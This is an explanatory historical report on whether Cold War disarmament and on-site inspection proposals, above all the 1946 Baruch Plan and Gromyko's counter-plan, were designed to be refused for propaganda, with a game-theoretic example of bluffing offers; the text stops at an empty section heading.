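# Were Western inspection demands designed to be refused? The argument that Cold War disarmament proposals were made for propaganda

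## What does it mean to say an inspection demand was designed to be refused?

From 1946 until the early 1980s the United States and its allies bargained with the Soviet Union over limits on atomic bombs, and later on armies, bombers, missiles and nuclear tests. Western governments usually insisted on some system of control, which usually included on-site inspection, meaning that people would enter the inspected state's territory to check compliance. Moscow mostly refused. Western spokesmen presented the refusals as proof that the Soviet Union did not want to disarm, and Soviet spokesmen replied that the inspectors would be spies.

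Some historians and political scientists have doubted both accounts. They argue that each superpower made disarmament proposals it expected the other to reject, then used the rejection to win public opinion. The American political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee gave this argument its name in their 1962 book, *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship*. The gamesmanship thesis concerns what governments wanted from their offers, and the papers that could settle that question stayed secret for decades.

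### Who negotiated, and what they proposed

The General Assembly created the first negotiating body, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. The members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb. President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan there on 14 June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), it was a modified version of a scheme by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, two senior officials, to put all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) under international control. On 19 June, according to CounterPunch (2007), Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan. By May 1948 the commission had reported an impasse. A second commission, for conventional armaments, also failed to reach agreement, and in January 1952 the Assembly replaced both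 with a single Disarmament Commission.

The talks became more businesslike in April 1954, when that commission set up a Subcommittee made up of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met privately, in five series of sessions, until September 1957. In their study of Soviet policy, written for an arms control project at MIT, Clemens and Griffiths date the visible change in the Soviet position from September 1954.

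Moscow complained throughout that it was outnumbered, and it was right. Ten of the Disarmament Commission's twelve members had military treaties with the United States. When the Assembly enlarged the commission to twenty-five, sixteen were American allies, and the Soviet Union boycotted it. The blocs did not get equal numbers until 1959, when a ten-nation committee was formed with five states from each. An eighteen-nation committee that included eight neutral and non-aligned members followed in 1962. After that, the largest questions moved to direct talks between the superpowers, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

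The table lists the main proposals. The entries up to 1959 come largely from Nogee's *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960). The date of Open Skies comes from *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by CNA, an American defence research centre.

| Date | Proposer | Terms, with any checking | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1946 | United States (Baruch Plan) | An international authority owns all atomic production and inspects everywhere; no veto over punishing violators | Soviet rejection |
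| 19 June 1946 | Soviet Union | A treaty outlawing atomic weapons, with minimal control | Western rejection |
| 1948 | Soviet Union | The five permanent members of the Security Council cut all forces by a third; no verification | Western rejection |
| 1949 | France | States publish figures on their forces and let others verify them | Soviet rejection, as intelligence-gathering without disarmament |
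| 28 May 1952 | United States, Britain, France | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for China, the Soviet Union and the United States | Hardly any discussion, during the Korean War |
| June 1954 | Britain and France | Disarmament in stages, with control in stages | Soviet acceptance as a basis for negotiation |
| 10 May 1955 | Soviet Union | Troop ceilings at Western levels, an end to nuclear tests and to foreign bases; control posts at strategic centres | No agreement |
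| 21 July 1955 | United States (Open Skies) | Exchange of military blueprints and mutual aerial inspection | Soviet rejection |
| 14 June 1957 | Soviet Union | Suspension of nuclear tests, with control posts on Soviet soil | American acceptance "in principle", with conditions |
| October 1958 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Talks on a test ban with about 180 control posts and some on-site inspections | Dispute over staffing, vetoes and the number of inspections |
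| 18 September 1959 | Soviet Union (Khrushchev) | General and complete disarmament, the abolition of all national armed forces beyond police, in four years | No agreement |
| December 1961 | United States and Soviet Union | Joint principles for general and complete disarmament under international control | Unanimous General Assembly approval; no treaty |
| August 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Ban on all tests except underground ones; no on-site inspection | Treaty in force |
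| 1969–1972 | United States and Soviet Union (SALT) | Limits on missiles, which each side checks with its own satellites | Two agreements |
| November 1981 | United States | No new American medium-range missiles in Europe if Moscow scraps its own | Soviet rejection; Soviet walkout in November 1983 |

The three arms limitation agreements in this list that governments concluded, one in 1963 and two in 1972, did not require inspectors on Soviet soil.

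### Why inspectors cost Moscow more

Under mutual inspection, each side would have admitted the other's inspectors, but Washington would have learned much more than Moscow. A Soviet analyst in the 1950s could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers, congressional hearings and published budgets. The Soviet state published little of the kind and kept large areas closed to foreigners. Khrushchev complained to Eisenhower at Geneva in 1955 that aerial inspection amounted to espionage. Nogee, who had little sympathy for the Soviet position in general, accepted the underlying concern. He wrote that strict control would open up Soviet secrets far more than Western ones, and that given the relative openness of Western societies "this fear is justified".

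Soviet negotiators also objected to the people who would run the inspections. Any international board would have a non-Communist majority, and Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet people could not count on such a majority's goodwill. *Pravda* doubted that anyone could find "independent people" to staff a control agency. The Soviet side therefore asked for either a veto or equal numbers, and the inspection it did offer was very limited. At the conference on surprise attack in late 1958, Western experts suggested stationing observers at almost every major airfield used by long-range aircraft. The Soviet counter-proposal allowed at most six ground posts in the Soviet Union, with no more than four officers each, half of them Soviet citizens. By Nogee's count, that left twelve foreigners to watch the movements of the entire Soviet army.

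Philip Noel-Baker, the British disarmament campaigner who won the 1959 Nobel Peace Prize, explained the same refusals differently. According to Nogee, he argued in *The Arms Race* (1958) that Moscow refused controls because the disarmament on offer was too small to justify them. If he was right, Moscow might have accepted inspection in return for more disarmament, and it refused because the West had misjudged what to offer.

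Western governments had serious reasons for wanting inspectors. They feared that democracies would keep a disarmament treaty while a closed state secretly broke it. By 1955 even Soviet negotiators conceded that no known method could find a hidden store of bombs. So an American official could sincerely believe in inspection and also know, from years of experience, that the Soviets would refuse it. This is the main reason these proposals are hard to judge.

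### The package, the joker and the audience

Nogee described the tactic in 1960, two years before his book with Spanier. A government proposes a package of disarmament measures with wide popular appeal but includes "at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept", which Nogee called the joker. The other side has to reject the whole package, and the proposer can then say that the other side opposes disarmament as such.

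Nogee also used the joker to explain why the two sides kept moving closer on particular points without ever reaching agreement, which had puzzled observers. Negotiators could safely give ground on one clause, he argued, because another clause was there to block the deal. In his history of the talks on troop numbers, the Soviet Union asked each great power in 1948 to cut its forces by a third, which would have left the larger Soviet army just as dominant. In May 1955 Moscow dropped that demand and accepted the West's own ceilings, but it now required every state to give up its bases on foreign soil, which for the West meant dissolving its alliances. By April 1957 Moscow had accepted a newer, higher American figure of 2.5 million men, while asking for a cut to 1.5 million in the next stage. The Americans offered lower ceilings for later stages, but only if the two sides made progress on political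 disputes.

Nogee found the same tactic on both sides of the argument over nuclear tests. Soviet proposals of 1955 and April 1957 asked for an end to testing but left out any control system, although Washington was certain to insist on one. In June 1957 Moscow agreed to control posts on its territory. The Western powers then also required a controlled halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, a condition Nogee called the American joker. But his own narrative shows that Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, had already tied a test ban to a production halt in January 1957, five months before the Soviet concession, arguing that stockpiles would otherwise go on growing. Washington therefore did not invent the condition to avoid an agreement, though it may have kept it for that reason. It formally dropped the condition early in 1959.

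A proposal designed to be refused needs an audience. For Nogee, the audience was world opinion, which the General Assembly reflected imperfectly, and the peoples to whom each government appealed over the heads of their rulers. Neutral states mattered a good deal. India raised the dangers of testing at the UN in April 1954, after American explosions in the Pacific, and in 1959 the Assembly voted 78 to 0 to encourage the test-ban negotiators. Allies were also an audience, since a proposal that split the Western governments or turned their voters against them was worth making even if it failed. Voters were most active near the end of the period. In *Disarmament Movements in the United States*, Clotfelter describes the large movements that rose in western Europe and the United States between 1981 and 1983 against new missiles and in favour of a nuclear freeze.

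By then the idea was familiar inside the American government. In *Nuclear Arms Control* (1986), a paper for the State Department's training institute, Captain Richard Davis of the US Navy described the talks of his day as theatre. Both sides, he wrote, publicly made proposals they knew the other could not accept, then accused each other of intransigence. He thought this was useful because Western publics wanted agreements but distrusted the Soviet Union, and endless negotiations spared them from choosing.

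Nogee qualified his argument in ways that later summaries tend to omit. He denied that leaders on either side were simply deceiving the public. He allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points that the proposer meant to give up, and that others may have come from disputes between departments of the proposing government. Nogee saw the pattern more clearly in Soviet proposals than in Western ones. He identified an American joker in the Baruch Plan, the demand to give up the veto over punishing violators, but declined to question the sincerity of the plan as a whole.

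### What the other accounts claimed, and on what evidence

Noel-Baker wrote as an advocate. He thought a real chance of a treaty had opened in May 1955 and that the Western governments let it go. His account supports part of the gamesmanship thesis but counts against the rest, because he took the Soviet offer seriously. Bernhard Bechhoefer's *Postwar Negotiations for Arms Control* (1961), by contrast, is a long history of the negotiations. It is useful here for the order of events, which readers need to tell whether a condition came before or after a concession.

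Alva Myrdal ran neutral Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, according to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, and took part in the Geneva negotiations. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), Myrdal thought the superpowers were playing together against everyone else, and that both preferred an arms race they could manage to a disarmament that would cost them their standing. Spanier and Nogee use "game" to mean a competition between the superpowers for the good opinion of everyone else. Myrdal held the two superpowers equally responsible for the danger, although, as Kirkus Reviews noted at the time, she also concluded that the United States had begun the build-up and had sabotaged several openings. The New York Review of Books later connected her charge of "subterfuges and half-truths" with the long failure to agree on a complete test ban.

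Whether the superpowers were competing or colluding, we would expect a stream of proposals that nobody accepts. The difference should show in how they treated third parties such as India and Sweden. If they were competing, they should have tried to outdo each other to win these countries' support, but if they were colluding, they should have jointly resisted any request that would bind them both.

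None of these writers could see the internal files. Nogee cites UN records, State Department publications, Senate collections of documents, published letters between heads of government, and newspapers. Noel-Baker could quote the verbatim records of the private Subcommittee, which had come out by 1958. The classified papers took far longer to come out. Matthew Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) used declassified documents to argue that Washington did not want a treaty in 1955. Evangelista had to request one of them himself, a June 1955 memorandum on disarmament policy from the Secretary of Defense to Eisenhower. Officials had refused to release much of it in 1982, and the full text became available only in July 1989.

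Early writers could show what each government offered, when it changed its terms, and how it exploited a refusal, but they had to infer how it would have felt if the other side had accepted.

### Wanting refusal, gaining either way, expecting refusal

People who call a disarmament proposal propaganda may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

In the strongest sense, which this report uses from here on, a proposal is designed to be refused when its author prefers a public refusal to acceptance. Lenin's government provides a clear early example, if the encyclopedia article *Arms Control* is right that its 1922 disarmament proposal was meant to expose capitalist hypocrisy. Showing that a proposal was designed this way requires evidence of how the government valued a deal, such as a memorandum warning that the other side might say yes.

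A weaker claim is that the proposer stood to gain whether the demand was accepted or refused. Such a proposer may be entirely sincere, meaning that it prefers acceptance and would carry out the deal. A government that writes "if they refuse, we shall at least win the argument" in an internal paper has shown only that it saw some consolation in being refused.

The weakest claim is that the proposer expected refusal, which does not mean the proposer wanted it. Trade unions, litigants and diplomats regularly ask for things they expect not to get, because asking takes little effort or because they want the request on record for a later round. Nogee's evidence that Washington knew the Soviet attitude to the veto, and that Moscow knew the American attitude to uncontrolled bans, is good support for the claim that they expected refusal. His word "joker" suggests that they also wanted it, which the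 public record did not show.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose a government can either make a proposal or stay silent, and silence is worth 0. The government is bluffing, because acceptance would force it to stop a weapons programme it values. Acceptance is therefore worth −10, while a refusal is worth +3 in UN votes and calmer allies. Only the proportions between these numbers matter.

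Let *p* be the chance that the other side accepts. The expected value of proposing is

−10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 13*p*.

This is greater than 0, the value of silence, only when *p* is below 3/13, or about 23%. In general, if a bluffer loses *L* when its proposal is accepted and gains *R* when it is refused, proposing is better than silence when *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *L*). If the loss from acceptance rises to 30, the threshold falls to about 9%, so a bluffer with more to lose has to be more confident of refusal.

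Other governments with different values can make the same proposal. The table compares four of them at a 10% and a 40% chance of acceptance.

| Proposer | Value of acceptance | Value of refusal | Expected value at *p* | At 10% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | −10 | +3 | 3 − 13*p* | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| Gains either way, prefers refusal | +1 | +3 | 3 − 2*p* | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Gains either way, prefers acceptance | +10 | +3 | 3 + 7*p* | 3.7 | 5.8 |
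| Sincere, and loses face if refused | +10 | −1 | 11*p* − 1 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

At 10%, all four make the proposal and expect it to fail. An observer who knows only that a government proposed something it expected to fail cannot tell which of the four it is.

If the other side then moves towards the terms and the chance of acceptance rises from 10% to 40%, the value of the proposal to the bluffer falls to −2.2. The bluffer can withdraw it and return to 0, less the embarrassment of withdrawing. Or it can add a condition that pushes the chance of acceptance back down to 10%, which restores a value of 1.7, less the embarrassment of changing the terms. If the two moves are equally embarrassing, the bluffer adds the condition, because it can still win the prize for refusal. It stands by its offer and risks an unwanted acceptance only if both moves would leave it worse off. Close and well-informed spectators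 make both moves more embarrassing, so the publics that make bluffing attractive can also force the bluffer into a deal.

Both of the sincere governments in the table gain when acceptance becomes more likely, so neither has any reason to add a condition just to make it less likely. As acceptance approaches, a bluffer should therefore tend to add conditions or withdraw, while a sincere proposer should hold its terms or ease them. A proposer that gains either way but prefers refusal is harder to identify. It loses only 0.6 when the chance of acceptance rises from 10% to 40%, so even slight embarrassment will keep it from adding conditions.

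Sincere governments sometimes add conditions late, for good reasons. A new clause can make the deal more valuable. Suppose refusal is worth 3 to the proposer, and the clause raises the value of acceptance from 10 to 25 but cuts the chance of acceptance from 40% to 20%. The expected value of the proposal then rises from 5.8 to 7.4. New facts can also justify a late condition. In 1959 American negotiators brought new data from an underground test series to the Geneva talks. The data suggested that hidden explosions were harder to detect than the experts of 1958 had thought, which pointed towards more inspection. Soviet experts all but rejected the later American studies. The timing suited people in Washington who were losing enthusiasm for a test ban, but the seismological problem was real. A late condition is therefore evidence of bluffing to the extent that it adds little to the deal and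 the proposer already knows the other side will not accept it.

The prediction also cannot identify a bluffer while the chance of acceptance stays under 23%, because the bluffer can repeat the same offer for years and appear sincere. A bluffer can be distinguished from a sincere negotiator only in cases where one side moved a long way towards the other's terms, as Moscow did in May 1955 and again in June 1957.

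## Was the Baruch Plan of 1946 written to be rejected?

Nogee found an American "joker" in the Baruch Plan, a term the other side could not accept, but still believed that Washington was sincere about the plan as a whole. He had only the public record. Historians can now use the American drafting papers to trace who added the veto clause, what advice Baruch received, and how sure his staff became that Moscow would refuse.

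### From Bush's stages to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the war, gave Secretary of State James Byrnes the first detailed scheme in November 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes its three stages. Countries would first open their basic research to one another's scientists through a UN agency. They would then set up a UN inspection system and gradually exchange information about raw materials and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Bush meant the first stage to test whether Moscow would keep its side of a bargain before anything important was at stake. Washington would lose little by sharing the basic science, since much of it was already public.

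In December Byrnes took to Moscow a looser version in which one stage could begin before the previous one had finished, and Stalin agreed to create a UN commission. In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to chair a committee on the subject, partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Acheson's committee handed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

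The consultants did not trust inspection alone. If each state ran its own atomic plants, inspectors would have to catch it diverting small amounts of uranium from legitimate work. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national mine or bomb factory would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would end up far ahead.

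A weak point in their scheme was Oppenheimer's hope of "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that the method was not foolproof, other scientists attacked it within weeks, and it does not work. But the consultants gambled on this unproven technique because it would let countries have atomic power without also having bombs, and people who hoped for a refusal would hardly have needed it.

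They had also considered the plan's risks. In the letter that sent the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to Byrnes on 17 March, Acheson (1946) warned that Washington would have to reveal some secrets merely to discuss the plan. He estimated that, for a country able to build a bomb within five years, these might shorten the work "by as much as a year". Bush signed the letter, as did General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, who had little faith in international control. The signatories presented the report, in the consultants' phrase, "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".

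Acheson's committee said the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but it would not say when and left that choice to the American government.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch in March 1946 largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch, who was seventy-five, did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report, and he spent months arguing over its terms before he spoke at the UN. The table compares that report and its covering letter with his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

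| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, 14 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the mines and dangerous plants? | The authority owns and operates all of them | The authority owns or manages whatever could endanger world security; private industry keeps a larger role in mining and refining |
| Who checks the remaining civilian work? | The authority, by licence and inspection | The same |
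| What comes first? | Control of raw materials, then of factories, then of explosives | A survey of raw materials |
| What happens to violators? | No terms | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" |
| Can a great power veto the punishment? | No terms | No |
| When does American bomb-making stop? | At some stage that Washington will choose | Once the control system works and penalties are in force |
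| What happens to existing bombs? | No terms | Disposal under the treaty |

Inspection was already in the consultants' scheme, although Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, lists it among Baruch's additions. The order of the steps also predated Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe call the opening survey a "hidden U.S. veto", because Moscow would have to show where its uranium lay before the United States gave up anything, and Washington could then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its research and of its ores, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The objection is fair, but Acheson's letter already described the transfer of control as "beginning in the field of raw material production". Men who wanted an agreement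 had written the lopsided sequence, so it is not evidence that Baruch wanted a refusal.

Baruch was slightly clearer about the bombs than the consultants had been. He named the conditions under which manufacture would stop, but he gave no date and did not explain who would decide whether the system was working. *Pravda* soon asked why the Americans could go on producing bombs through most of the process.

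According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, the consultants had deliberately kept enforcement out of their report because it would suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch made punishment central, listing offences from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the authority. He told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". In 1946 the Security Council had a majority friendly to Washington. Under Baruch's terms, that majority could have voted to act against the Soviet Union, and Moscow could not have blocked it.

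### Signs that Washington wanted a refusal

The historian Shane Maddock gives the harshest reading. Zaidi and Dafoe cite his *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) for the view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The veto clause is the best evidence for this view, because Baruch's critics said that it added little to the deal and that Moscow was almost certain to refuse it.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause achieved nothing. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the United Nations would already have failed, and the other members could act together or go to war whether or not anyone had cast a veto. Wallace made this argument publicly in September 1946. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to wreck any chance of Russian acceptance.

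Baruch also had plenty of warning that the Soviets would probably refuse. In June Admiral William Leahy, the President's military chief of staff, sent him advice that favoured lifting the veto on this one question but added, "Difficulty in obtaining agreement on such a repeal is foreseen." In a top secret paper of January 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had thought that foreign inspection of American factories was unlikely to be accepted and that free inspection in other countries was "equally unlikely". Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, says it was "pretty well accepted" that the Soviets would not go along.

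Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, who had helped write the March report, were dismayed. When Lilienthal heard of Baruch's appointment, he wrote in his journal that the job needed somebody the Russians would not suspect of merely trying "to put them in a hole". Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But in 1948 he also wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" to the question of why the talks had failed.

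Baruch's additions also benefited from the goodwill that the Lilienthal report had earned. A week after the speech, the British weekly The Spectator (1946) called the American attitude "responsible and enlightened", mainly because of the report. It praised the report as the best practical statement of what control required and described it as the basis of Baruch's proposals. Readers of that article would have had trouble understanding why Moscow objected, which is the effect Nogee expected a joker to have.

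The American delegation then treated the talks partly as a publicity contest. On 19 June, Gromyko responded with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and leave inspection for later. Baruch's team did not want to reject it openly so soon, but told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept it. By September, Baruch was worrying about even the smallest shifts in public support. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the proposed international authority or the stages for carrying out the plan.

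In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that the Soviet government wanted freedom to follow its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that Moscow would refuse international inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs, which gave Baruch's staff a reason to stop seeking an agreement.

Baruch nevertheless pressed for a formal vote before the end of the year. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he hoped the vote would show how unreasonable the Soviet objections were, even if the plan failed. The Atomic Energy Commission voted on 31 December, ten in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place the vote in the Security Council.) The vote could not produce a treaty, because the commission only sent reports to the Security Council,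 where Moscow had a veto. Four days later Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal".

Baruch also had a practical reason to hurry. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were about to leave the Security Council, and therefore the commission, so a delay would have meant explaining six months of work to new members. Even so, the vote looks like an attempt to gain credit from the Soviet refusal. But a sincere government whose offer had failed would probably have done the same, so the December vote is weak evidence of what Baruch wanted in June.

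### Signs that Washington would have taken a yes

American officials were arguing for sanctions without a veto before Baruch was appointed. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote that any control scheme needed inspection, that penalties for violations were "equally vital", and that the UN probably could not apply them because of the veto. They wrote this in a secret paper for other officials, five months before Baruch's speech, so they did not invent the idea to embarrass Moscow. They may still have been wrong about its value, as Acheson thought.

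The Chiefs also gave a self-interested reason for wanting a deal. American industry was concentrated in a few places, which made the country especially vulnerable to atomic bombs, and the American lead would "wane with the passage of time". They saw no realistic inspection system yet, but concluded that "every effort must continue to be made" to create one.

Other parts of the same paper point the opposite way. "The United States should not destroy its bombs", the Chiefs wrote, and "Progress should not be hurried." They also disliked the idea of foreign inspectors in American factories. The Chiefs were probably unwilling to carry out the deal. They wanted to control everyone else's atomic work while the United States kept its stockpile, at least until there was a system they could trust. There might never have been one, since no inspection could be completely effective and, in their view,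 "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

Leahy took much the same position. He believed that fear of punishment was the "only promising means" of making states comply, and he opposed any limit on American bomb-making until inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective". His letter cannot have been the source of Baruch's clause, because the State Department's published collection of these papers, *United States policy at the United Nations*, prints it after Truman's policy memorandum to Baruch of 7 June. But the letter shows that a senior officer with no part in the drafting had reached the same view of the veto.

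Truman's instructions are the most quoted evidence in the dispute. In a letter to Baruch of 10 July, which the encyclopedia essay *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes, he refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. He wanted to keep the punishment clause because he believed that the Second World War could have been avoided if Henry Stimson, Secretary of State when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, had been able to threaten force. He thought the veto left the Security Council just as helpless against Moscow.

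Truman's refusal was conditional, though it can sound like an order to make the talks fail. If Moscow had accepted Baruch's whole scheme, with an international owner for every mine and dangerous plant, the rest of the world would have been unable, or nearly unable, to arm. Truman's letter ruled out Gromyko's proposal to disarm first and verify later, but not the American plan. On 20 June he had told reporters that he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it" and that the two sides might reach an agreement, according to the Truman Library transcript (1946). The July letter deserves more weight because he wrote it in private, and presidents say such things in public whether they believe them or not.

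Much of the evidence against Baruch is that he refused to compromise, but he could have refused and still wanted the deal. Suppose he most wanted the Soviets to accept the plan as written, saw some benefit in a refusal, and thought a softened deal that kept the Soviet veto was worse than no deal. He would have rejected every concession and not been very upset when the talks failed. A negotiator who wanted the plan rejected would have behaved the same way. Moscow never came close enough to accepting the American terms to show whether Baruch wanted them accepted.

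Zaidi and Dafoe's account of Baruch and his associates fits this pattern quite well. In their summary of the historical literature, these men thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They did not try harder to reach agreement because they preferred no deal to a weaker one, and no deal would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

That confidence rested on bad information. Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and it took four. Secrecy rules kept scientists who expected a much shorter interval from arguing the point freely. The American arsenal was also smaller than officials imagined. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.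 If the President and his advisers had known these things, they would have been much less comfortable without a deal. Their mistake helps explain why they accepted failure so calmly, even if they had not planned it.

### What the historians conclude

Barton Bernstein's "The Quest for Security" (1974) blames both governments, concluding that neither was ready in 1945 or 1946 to take the risks the other required for an agreement. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980), the book on which Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, puts more weight on the American belief in a lasting atomic monopoly. On Herken's evidence, Truman was attracted to international control early in 1946 but lost interest by midyear, after deciding that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

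David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet side, and others find that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. The introduction to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, refers readers to Holloway and says it is doubtful that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. If so, the consultants' gentler version would have failed too, and Baruch's clause did not prevent a treaty. This does not tell us what Baruch intended, because he could have added the clause to block an agreement that was already impossible.

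Maddock sees the plan as a ploy, but Leneice Wu, in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study written for Congress before most of the secret papers were available, argued that the Americans had misjudged the problem. They relied too much on a technical scheme of control and gave too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The drafting history gives her some support. The consultants spent seven weeks on how an authority could run mines and reactors, and most of the early American proposals barely considered how Moscow would respond. Stimson had once imagined that the Soviet Union might liberalise its government in exchange for atomic information.

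Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, the two countries were in conflict over Europe and Iran, and support for control was shallow in both capitals. They think better diplomacy would not have helped much, because agreement would have needed something as drastic as a Soviet Union content with junior status. They also state that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda, and that Moscow was negotiating for propaganda and to learn about the American programme.

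If that date is right, Baruch presented the plan at about the time its sponsors stopped believing in it. But the date is probably too neat. Zaidi and Dafoe take it mainly from other historians, and it is hard to reconcile with Truman's private letter to Baruch in July, in which he was still explaining why the punishment clause mattered. Lindsay's October memorandum is the clearest sign that Baruch's staff saw no point in going on, but there were doubters earlier. A month before the speech, Time reported that Washington "means to wait & see", because officials thought the American bomb was restraining Soviet policy.

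The most modest of the three claims, that Washington expected a refusal, is the best supported. The Joint Chiefs, Leahy and Acheson all foresaw serious difficulty before or soon after Baruch spoke. The claim that Washington stood to gain whether or not the plan was accepted is also well supported, at least from the autumn of 1946, when Baruch wanted a vote that could not produce a treaty. It was probably true in June as well, given how much American officials valued their atomic monopoly.

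The evidence for the strongest claim, that Baruch preferred a Soviet refusal to a Soviet acceptance, is much thinner. It consists of the veto clause, Maddock's reading of Baruch's motives and the Joint Chiefs' reluctance to part with the bombs. It includes no paper in which Baruch, Truman or one of their advisers worried that Moscow might say yes. That absence is not conclusive, because people rarely write memoranda about things they don't expect to happen. The case is weakest for the inspection demand, which Baruch inherited from Lilienthal's consultants. They wanted an agreement and had tried to design one that could work.

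## What do Soviet records show about Moscow's own disarmament offers?

Historians can trace Baruch's veto clause through the American files from one official to the next. They have no Soviet record as full for the plan Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch spoke, or for most of Moscow's later disarmament offers. The best evidence is a small set of cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last three months of 1946. The two men wrote frankly about tactics but hardly mentioned whether they wanted an agreement.

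### Gromyko's plan and the Soviet bomb

Gromyko asked states to sign a convention banning atomic weapons and to destroy all finished and unfinished bombs within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Under his proposal, control would come later, and each government would punish violators on its own soil. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946. He said thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states kept researching these weapons and held large stocks during the war.

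In *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams (2005) applies the gamesmanship thesis to the plan, writing that Moscow asked Washington to disarm before any control authority existed, "knowing that the Americans would refuse". He cites no Soviet document, but Moscow plausibly expected a refusal, since Washington had just proposed to keep its bombs until control was working.

But Moscow had little reason to want the refusal. If Washington had accepted, the United States would have scrapped its arsenal within three months, and no inspector would have entered the Soviet Union. Stalin could have gone on building his own bomb in secret. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, under a Special Committee headed by his security chief, Lavrentii Beria. Acceptance on these terms would have been worth far more to him than votes at the UN, so the plan does not fit the strong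 claim that its author preferred refusal. Moscow probably did not intend to keep its own side of the bargain, though, and in that sense the offer was not sincere either.

The main evidence on this point comes from Gromyko. Forty years later, he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb, and he added that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American ones. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway's guide to the cables for the Wilson Center, quotes the remark from a book by Gromyko's son. The remark is secondhand, and it is one man's opinion of another's intentions. But it is more credible because Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, dealt with Stalin for years, and was admitting something that reflected badly on his own diplomacy.

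The Soviet bomb programme alone would be weaker evidence, because the United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated, and a country without the bomb had good reason to keep working on one until a ban took effect. Moscow also had a serious argument for putting the ban first. As Wallace complained, Baruch's order of steps exposed the Soviet Union to risk first. Gromyko's order put all the risk on Washington instead.

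### Skobeltsyn's complaint

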